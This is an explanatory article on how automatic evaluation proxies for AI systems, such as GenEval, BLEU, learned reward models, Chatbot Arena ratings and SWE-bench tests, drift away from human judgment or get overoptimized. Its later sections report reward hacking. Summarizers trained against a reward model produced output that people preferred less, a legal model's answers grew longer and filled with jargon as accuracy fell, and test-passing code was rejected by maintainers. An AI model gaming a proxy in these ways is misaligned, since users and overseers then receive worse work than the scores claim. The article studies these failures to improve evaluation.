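Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people judge images generated from GenEval prompts by eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model produced one image per prompt, and three annotators decided whether the image matched the prompt. Six models were trained on long, detailed prompts, so the researchers also tested them on expanded versions of the GenEval prompts. The study collected 23,226 annotations.

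The table gives the results for the original prompts. The gap is the human score minus the GenEval score, and the last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap if GenEval always erred on 17% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
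| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the human scores for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. That gap is several times the gains that papers were reporting. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement "benchmark drift."

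They trace it to GenEval's models, which predate the new image generators. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognized a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labeled one generated by Bagel as a bench. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labeled the toothbrush as a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms or hands and birds are often in the sky.

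### How much of the gap is drift

A growing gap does not prove that GenEval became worse at judging newer images. Let *H* be the share of a model's images that people accept, *f* the share of those that GenEval wrongly fails, and *g* the share of bad images that it wrongly passes. Then

$$\text{gap}=fH-g(1-H).$$

If both error rates equal *e*, the gap is *e*(2*H* − 1). It is zero for a model that gets half its images right, and it grows as models improve, even if the judge's error rate stays the same. The 83% agreement at release suggests an *e* of 17%, which gives the last column of the table. For the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art (the last four rows), this predicts an average gap of 12.4 points, and the observed average is 11.9. Better image models could therefore account for most of the growth on their own.

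The 17% error rate is probably too high, since it counts disagreements with individual annotators, and GenEval erred on only 9% of the images where annotators were unanimous. With an error rate of 12%, the expected gap for Gemini would be 10 points instead of 17.7, so real drift could account for more of the observed gap.

The expanded prompts give firmer evidence that GenEval's error rates differ between models. People accepted about 95% of the images from each of the four state-of-the-art models. With so few bad images, the unknown *g* has little effect on the scores, so *f* can be estimated within a narrow range. GenEval wrongly failed 8% to 14% of Qwen-Image's good images and 9% to 15% of Bagel's, compared with 15% to 19% of Gemini's and 16% to 21% of Flux's.

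GenEval can change the order of models when it fails a larger share of good images from some models than from others. If that share were the same for every model, GenEval would compress the scores at the top but keep the order. Release date does not fully explain the differences in this share, because Flux came out in 2024, before Bagel and Qwen-Image.

### Three rank correlations from one study

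The same human scores give very different rank correlations depending on which models and prompts are included. The intervals for Spearman's coefficient come from Bonett and Wright's formula.

| Models | Number | Spearman correlation | 95% interval | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, original prompts | 8 | 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.99 | 0.98 |
| State of the art, original prompts | 4 | 0.40 | −0.92 to 0.99 | 0.91 |
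| All with expanded prompts | 6 | 0.09 | −0.78 to 0.84 | 0.48 |

Across all eight models, GenEval's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with human scores, but GenEval ranks Gemini, the model with the highest human score, third. The correlation is high because the two oldest models are so much worse than the others that they are easy to rank last. Someone who validated GenEval on all eight models would probably have concluded from this correlation that the benchmark was sound.

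The two low coefficients are also weak evidence. Their intervals include nearly every possible value, and range restriction alone should lower them somewhat. The human ranking of the best models is also uncertain, because with 553 images per model, a difference of up to about 3 points between two of them could be chance. Gemini led Qwen-Image by 0.7 points on the original prompts, and reversing their order would raise the coefficient over the four state-of-the-art models from 0.4 to 0.8. With the expanded prompts, the top four human scores were within 1.9 points of one another.

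The comparison between Gemini and Bagel gives clearer evidence of a ranking error. The share of images that people accepted was 5.4 points higher for Gemini than for Bagel, a difference of about three standard errors. GenEval scored Bagel 3.4 points higher on the same images.

### GenEval 2 and its new judge

By late 2025 the best models were all close to the maximum on GenEval, so even a perfect judge could hardly have ranked them. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced both the prompts and the judge. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", with three to ten requirements each. Humans judged that the best model met every requirement on only 35.8% of prompts.

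The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per requirement, for example how many bicycles are in the image. It records the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to the correct answer. Two averages over the *N* requirements follow:

$$\text{AM}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k,\qquad \text{GM}=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{N}p_k\Big)^{1/N}.$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of requirements that the image meets. The geometric mean (GM) falls toward zero if the image clearly fails even one requirement, so it serves as a proxy for meeting the whole prompt. In one example, an image met five of seven requirements but had the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows. Its AM was 0.71 and its GM was 0.01.

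The researchers compared judges by the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The probability was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA's geometric mean and 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt.

Rank correlations do not show that the new benchmark is an improvement. Over the same eight models, the geometric mean has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human scores, and the interval of 0.54 to 0.99 overlaps almost completely with GenEval's. The arithmetic mean reproduces the human order exactly. Gemini is again the outlier, this time in the other direction. Its geometric mean was 44.6 and its human score 31.0, an excess of 13.6 points, while no other model's excess was above 8.5. (The geometric mean is not a percentage of correct images, so some excess is no surprise.)

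#### Does it drift less?

Kamath and colleagues tested for drift by running both scoring methods with vision-language models from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each judge did well on image generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. Across all images, switching from the oldest judge to the newest raised VQAScore's figure from 87.0% to 92.4%, but Soft-TIFA's only from 93.0% to 94.5%. Soft-TIFA may be less affected because a question about one object is easier to answer than a question about the whole scene when the image's style is unfamiliar.

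However, GenEval 2 uses the September 2025 judge, and all eight image generators came out before that judge did. The experiment therefore shows how Soft-TIFA performed over time with two older judges, but the current judge has not been tested on a newer generator. Kamath and colleagues say that a larger shift over a longer period could produce the same drift in Soft-TIFA. Soft-TIFA also already underrates models on verbs such as "chasing", giving the four state-of-the-art models an average of 31.4 when people gave them 65.0.

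Image generators have changed a lot since that study. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models from 1 to 10. Qwen-Image, which had the second-highest human score in the GenEval re-check, scored 2.70, near the bottom, while the best model, GPT Image 2, scored 9.10. The two studies used different prompts and criteria, but the models people most want to compare are no longer the ones on which Soft-TIFA was validated.

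#### A partial check in 2026

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) comes closest to a later human check of GenEval 2. The EPIC method generates an image, tests it against a list of the prompt's requirements, and then edits it or starts again. It raised one image generator's geometric mean score on GenEval 2 from 34.2 to 71.5.

The human evaluation used 200 prompts from DrawBench, another collection. In blind comparisons, volunteers judged EPIC's images against unrefined images from the same generator. EPIC's images won 54.1% of the comparisons on how well they matched the prompt, counting ties as half, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is compatible with the GenEval 2 result because DrawBench has different kinds of prompts and EPIC was built for prompts with many explicit requirements, but it leaves open how much of the 37-point gain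 people would notice. EPIC also refines images using checks much like Soft-TIFA's questions, so its score may have risen partly because it was optimizing for what the judge measures.

Mun and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 review the 227 EPIC images that the original GenEval had failed. It classified 190 of them (84%) as satisfying the prompt. Those 190 were about 9% of all the images EPIC made for that benchmark, in line with the lower false-fail rates from the human study. However, a language model made these judgments, and it did not review the images that GenEval had passed.

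### Earlier failures on a different kind of system

Something similar happened in machine translation two decades ago. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined seven Arabic-to-English entries from a 2005 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. Human judges ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. The squared Pearson correlation between BLEU and the judges' adequacy ratings was 0.14 with that entry included and 0.87 without it.

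The unusual entry was only partly automatic, because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. BLEU counts only exact matches, so the edited entry received no credit for saying that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference when the references described him as boycotting it.

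Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison with Systran, a translation program based on hand-written rules. They trained one statistical system on a full set of European Parliament proceedings and a second on 1/64 of it, a fraction they chose so that the second system's BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences, and they rated Systran well above the second statistical system despite Systran's lower BLEU score. Rule-based translation was the older technology, so a proxy can fail on old systems as well as new ones if they differ from those it was validated on.

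After large language models arrived, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) found that readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of earlier systems, while automatic metrics scored GPT-3 lower. The earlier systems had trained on example summaries from the same data sets that supplied the references, whereas GPT-3 worked from an instruction alone. Metrics that count words shared with the reference give higher scores to systems that have learned the references' style. The study covered very few systems, but the reversal was consistent enough to make the old validations a poor guide to this new kind of system.

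In image generation, CLIPScore had stopped being informative before GenEval appeared. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) collected 15,000 ratings of real photographs and images from four models for *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. People rated the photographs higher for both realism and fit to the caption, but the best models already matched the photographs on CLIPScore.

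### Proxies that held up

Failures are probably overrepresented among published re-checks, since finding that an old metric still works makes a less interesting paper. BLEU's correlation with adequacy was about 0.93 on the six similar statistical systems in the NIST evaluation, though with so few systems the confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.99. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended keeping BLEU for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways.

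*DefaultShift* (2026) tested whether an automatic evaluator, which identifies features such as an object's color, remains accurate on image models modified to run faster. It matched the majority of three human raters on 93.3% of clear cases for the reference model and on 89.5% and 90.7% for two accelerated models. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the audit had only 300 images, and the interval for the larger drop runs from −4.6 to 12.0 percentage points. GenEval's false-fail rates for Gemini and Qwen-Image differed by roughly 7 points, so an audit of this size could easily miss a bias large enough to change how models rank.

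*GenOlympiad* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to judge images from five generators. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 or the much newer GPT-5.6 changed few verdicts, and agreement between every pair of judges was above 96%. An older judge can thus still agree closely with people if the evaluation poses its questions well. On 117 questions that required evidence from the image, agreement with people was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when it first had to locate the evidence. These figures, like GenEval's 83%, come from the benchmark's developers at its release, so how well the judge will do on later generators is still unknown.

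### When the human standard moves

A re-check compares an old proxy with new human ratings, and the two could also disagree because the raters have changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for such a change in 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The votes compared pairs of frozen models, which are versions that their developers no longer changed. Arena voters can choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers are bad.

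For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise. It was still 1.57 points a month after they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversation. It also appeared in periods when the website did not change. The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, so newcomers alone do not explain the rise. People who joined later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first vote. The log contains no prompt texts, so a subtle change in what people asked could still account for part of the rise.

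Voters' choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, but the data for that period are sparse.

A shift in raters' standards matters whenever a validation combines human ratings from different dates. At the average rate, two equally good models rated six months apart would differ by about 10 percentage points in their share of "both are bad" votes, and a proxy that correctly scored them as equal would appear wrong. The shift doesn't cause this problem if people rate all the systems in the same period, because it affects every system alike.

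The GenEval re-check avoided this problem by having annotators rate old and new models in the same study. Their scores for the two oldest models were still close to GenEval's, so a general change in standards cannot explain the gap for Gemini. Rising standards would also have lowered the human scores, but Gemini's human score was far above its GenEval score.

Chen and colleagues also showed how to remove most of the shift. For each of 18 frozen models with enough votes, they estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes from pairs without that model, then subtracted it from the share for the model's own pairs. For example, if the share rises from 18% to 24% for one model's pairs and by 5 points for the other frozen pairs, the corrected rise is 1 point.

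Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. Afterward the average was 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend. That is more than chance would normally produce, so voters' standards did not shift by exactly the same amount for every model.

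## Systems optimized against the automatic score

A proxy can become less accurate when systems change, as GenEval did. The risk is greater when a developer uses the proxy score to build or choose the system, for example by training a model to raise the score or by keeping the highest-scoring of many versions. The correlation from an earlier validation may not hold for such a system, because it was measured on systems that nobody had chosen by their proxy scores.

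### The best of 100 variants

Suppose a developer has 100 variants of a system, and their proxy and human scores have a correlation of 0.5. If both scores are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and follow a bivariate normal distribution, a variant with proxy score *x* has an expected human score of 0.5*x*. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the top proxy scorer is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only 1.25 above it on the human score.

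| Variants tried | Winner's proxy score | Winner's human score, *r* = 0.5 | Winner's human score, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |

Choosing by the proxy is still worthwhile. With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the winner has only about an 8% chance of being worse than the average variant. But the proxy can be misleading when someone compares the winner with a system that wasn't selected by its proxy score. Suppose a second developer built a single system with a human score of 1.5. Its proxy score would typically be 0.75. The first developer's winner would then score far higher on the proxy (2.5 to 0.75), even though people would on average rate the winner lower (1.25 to 1.5).

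Retesting the winner on new items removes the part of its excess proxy score that was due to luck, but not a lasting bias in its favor. The proxy's correlation with human-judged quality also falls from 0.5 across all variants to 0.23 in the top tenth by proxy score, because the scores there span a narrower range (range restriction).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same result for a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the real share of any gain on the proxy is

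$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of noise}}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 means the noise has three times the variance of quality, so a quarter of each point gained is an actual gain in quality. (The 2.5 and 1.25 above differ by a factor of two instead of four because each score is in units of its own standard deviation.) Under these assumptions, stronger selection always raises expected quality, but by less than the proxy indicates.

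### Optimization beyond the validation sample

Quality can fall when optimization finds outputs that were rare or absent in the validation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a generator has three possible outputs for a prompt.

| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
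| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the generator's ordinary outputs, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.88. A validation with 30 random outputs would miss the third output 55% of the time and would then find a correlation of 1. The system could instead use best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| Outputs generated | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
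|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality first rises because the selection removes the second output. It then falls because a large batch usually contains the third. The proxy score rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from it.

Optimizing against a flawed proxy does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant gets every score wrong but still picks the best output. The paper also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others, which found that quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the kind of output that optimization produces.

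### Summaries optimized against a learned reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest experiment with human raters. Its proxy was a reward model trained to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer, and its human reference was the preferences of hired labelers.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to optimize summarization models against an early version of the reward model. They varied a penalty for moving away from the starting model to produce models ranging from lightly to heavily optimized. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with reference summaries written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores correlated negatively with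 human preferences.

The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score. When they chose by ROUGE, human preference peaked at a smaller number of summaries and at a much lower level than when they chose by any of the reward models.

They also measured agreement on pairs of summaries from the same model, before and after optimization. The table is for models with 6.7 billion parameters.

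| Agreement with a labeler | Summaries before optimization | Summaries after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The reward model's lower agreement with labelers after optimization may not be a failure of the model, since labelers also agreed less with one another, probably because the optimized model's summaries were closer in quality. If noisier labels were the only cause, the reward model's agreement would have fallen to about 64% and ROUGE's to about 55%. The reward model's agreement was close to that estimate, while ROUGE's was no better than chance. These estimates are rough because the labelers' 60.4% agreement with one another has a standard error of 6 points.

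### Fitted curves with a model in place of people

Mapping the rise and fall in detail would have taken too many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy and scored the optimized outputs with the gold model, without any human ratings.

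The amount of optimization is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *K*, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-*n* sampling it is

$$K=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

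The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. The researchers chose this form using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller losses, and more training comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000, however, were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. Increasing the size of the optimized model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the gold score peaked.

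The curves may overestimate human ratings because the proxies and the gold model had similar architectures, so they may have shared errors that the gold scores would not reveal. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. The RL curve also fit these methods, but a model, GPT-4, again judged quality in place of people.

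### Predicting the human gain in advance

Recent work returns to human ratings, though only for very mild optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human-rated quality as

$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt{K}+BK,\qquad A=\sqrt2\,r\,\sigma_H,$$

where *r* is the proxy's correlation with human scores and $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of the human scores, both across single outputs. The correlation therefore determines only how steeply the gain begins. The second coefficient, *B*, depends on how good the outputs with extreme proxy scores are, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves.

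One test used GPT-4o's scores for existing summaries as the proxy and repeated human ratings as the reference. The researchers estimated *A* and *B* from 30% of the summaries, then weighted the rest according to GPT-4o's scores and calculated their average human rating. At *K* = 0.10, the gain in human rating averaged 0.068 points. The two-term forecast was off by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.017 for a forecast from *A* alone.

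Choi and colleagues checked the method only up to *K* = 0.10, a narrow range, since choosing the better of just two outputs already gives a *K* of about 0.19. In a separate test, they trained a language model against one reward model and measured the gain with another. The language model achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given for the same *K*. Nobody has yet shown that ratings of ordinary outputs can predict how people will judge a heavily optimized system.

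### Translation systems that use the metric

Many machine translation systems now use a metric to choose their output, so the field offers plenty of evidence from practice. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system generates candidate translations, scores each one with a metric using the other candidates as references, and outputs the one with the highest score. The metric is the proxy, and ratings of the output translations are the human reference.

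Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* as using the same or related metrics for both tuning and evaluation. They had one model translate from English to Chinese and choose among 20 candidates per sentence. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to score translations.

| How the system chose | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
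| Ordinary decoding, no metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

The score from each of the two neural metrics rose clearly when the system used that metric to choose its output, and fell slightly when the system used the other. English to Chinese was the most extreme case, and the two metrics agreed in the other three language directions. LLM judges had the same problem. When a system translating from Chinese to English used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose its output, its average score from that judge rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while its COMET score fell.

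The drop in BLEU may only mean that the wording moved away from the reference. Human evaluation is needed to find out, and Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people consistently preferred metric-guided decoding to the usual alternatives. In the main human evaluation of *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), an early study of MBR with neural metrics, nine professional translators marked errors in context, and a major error counted five times as much as a minor one.

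The gains are thus often real, but the metric exaggerates them. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared neural metrics with human ratings and found that the metrics overestimated the quality of MBR output, even when the system had chosen its translations with a different neural metric. Pombal and colleagues found that COMET scored a system that used COMET for MBR too high relative to human ratings of its translations from WMT's 2024 campaign.

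Reporting a second metric is therefore not enough if it resembles the first. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reserved one metric for choosing translations, evaluated the chosen translations with five others, and added human evaluation for English to Japanese. Pombal and colleagues proposed a statistical correction that uses other metrics' scores to predict what the interfering metric's score would have been. The correction learns how the scores are related from systems that did not use the interfering metric. On WMT's 2024 data, the corrected scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs.

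The problem also affects public rankings. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favor systems that used metrics to choose their output. They published this ranking only to help participants write their papers, and planned to replace it with one based on human evaluation.

Using a metric to select training data seems to cause less distortion. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translations selected from a pool of 10 million. Selecting with the metric COMETKiwi instead of at random improved the model's scores on all nine metrics. However, each of the three metrics used for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it selected. The scores therefore do not show which selection was best, and people did not rate these models.

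### Llama 4 and private testing on LMArena

Developers can also optimize a model for human votes. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. The rating belonged to an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena, which ran the site, as saying that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Readers took the experimental version's rating as a proxy for how voters would rate the released model.

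LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but the released version was a different model, and when LMArena tested it, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

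In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 models that Meta tested privately on the site in the period before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. A company could test many variants, release the best, and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The dispute that followed was about how much this selection raises ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. By the selection arithmetic, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first result and about 27 to produce the second. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It estimates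 a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in.

That estimate is plausible for variants of equal quality. A rating from 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. As LMArena points out, the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is noise. But a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from that noise until enough new votes arrive.

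A variant that Arena voters really prefer keeps its advantage when new votes come in. Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. These intervals also overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if Arena votes reflect what other users want, but a developer can also use the tests to find the style that wins votes. Willison objected that the practice encourages companies to game the site and hides useful information about their other attempts.

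LMArena agreed to mark a released model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes if the company tests more than ten models in parallel. This deals with luck but not with tuning to voters' tastes. Many LLM judges and benchmarks use Arena ratings as their human reference, so selecting models for luck or for voters' tastes can also distort validations.

In their other experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard, an automatic proxy for these votes. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, and they report that it has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that no people had judged these answers. The experiment therefore shows that the Arena-Hard score is easy to raise,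 but not how much of the gain Arena voters would have noticed.

### Passing tests and merging code

Coding benchmarks usually count a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this proxy with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

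The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, approval was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the original problem.

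The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 changes, so the true approval rate for human-written code could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 29 points, which is substantial at either end. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. A small check supported this, finding only one wrongly failed issue among 27, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real projects can be too strict and reject valid solutions.

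The gap doesn't prove that optimization made the tests less reliable. METR had no comparable measurements from models not trained to pass tests, and even human-written changes can pass tests and fail review. Approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best when released.

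The gap is also weak evidence of whether the tests rank models correctly. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, a difference that tests can miss, but the study had only five models. METR adds that its results do not show a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to reviewers.

### Where optimization raised human ratings

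In Stiennon and colleagues' final results, people preferred the summaries of an optimized model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only on human-written examples, reached 43%. An optimized model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

These models stayed much closer to their starting points than the failed ones, with KL divergences of 18 and 14, compared with 250 for the paper's example of a heavily optimized model. Their reward models were also trained on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from already optimized models. The early reward model, which failed under heavy optimization, was trained on output from only one model trained by reinforcement learning, which had a divergence of 1.8. Because the final models had both advantages, we can't tell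 from the study which mattered more.

Gao and colleagues' RL curve gives some support for collecting new labels during optimization. If developers divide the optimization into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the predicted final score rises by β*d* ln *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which the researchers did not test.

Kovacs and colleagues also found that people rated translations from MBR decoding higher when it used an ensemble of metrics instead of a single one. MBR decoding chooses among a model's own candidates, which limits how strange the output can become. Training a model directly on a metric has no such limit, and Pombal and colleagues cite work in which models optimized for BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

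Training on a proxy unrelated to quality can make a model worse even while it stays close to the starting model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward and compared its answers with labeled correct answers instead of human ratings. The correlation between the proxy and correctness stayed near zero during training. Accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th training steps, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

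## Study designs that establish more with few systems

Few teams can collect human ratings for fifty unrelated systems. Other study designs provide more evidence from a small number of systems, but each reduces only some of the uncertainty.

| Change to the study | What becomes more certain | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More items or ratings, including proxy scores on the whole test set | Agreement on the tested systems | Agreement on other systems |
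| More unrelated systems | Agreement on systems of the same kind | New or optimized systems |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | Which proxy agrees better with people on the tested systems | Whether it would on others |
| Prediction-powered evaluation | The quality of one new system | Any system that people have not rated |
| Validation of differences, as in drug trials | How large a proxy gap must be to matter | Systems unlike the tested ones |
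| Holding out the newest systems | Whether the proxy survived one past change in systems | Whether it will survive the next |

### Pairs of systems are not independent

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the proxy and the human raters put in the same order. It equals (τ + 1)/2 if there are no ties, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. WMT used it to rank translation metrics from 2021 to 2023.

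Ten systems form 45 pairs, which sounds like a much larger sample than ten. But each system appears in nine of those pairs, so a proxy that badly overrates one system can get several pairs wrong at once. For a worthless proxy, the known variance of τ shows how much the overlap matters. Pairwise accuracy over *n* unrelated systems varies as much as the share of heads in

$$\frac{9n(n-1)}{2(2n+5)}$$

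independent coin flips. That is about 16 flips for the 45 pairs from ten systems, and 38 for the 190 pairs from 20 systems. The number of pairs grows with the square of *n*, but the information grows only in proportion to *n*. An interval that treats 45 pairs as 45 observations is therefore too narrow.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

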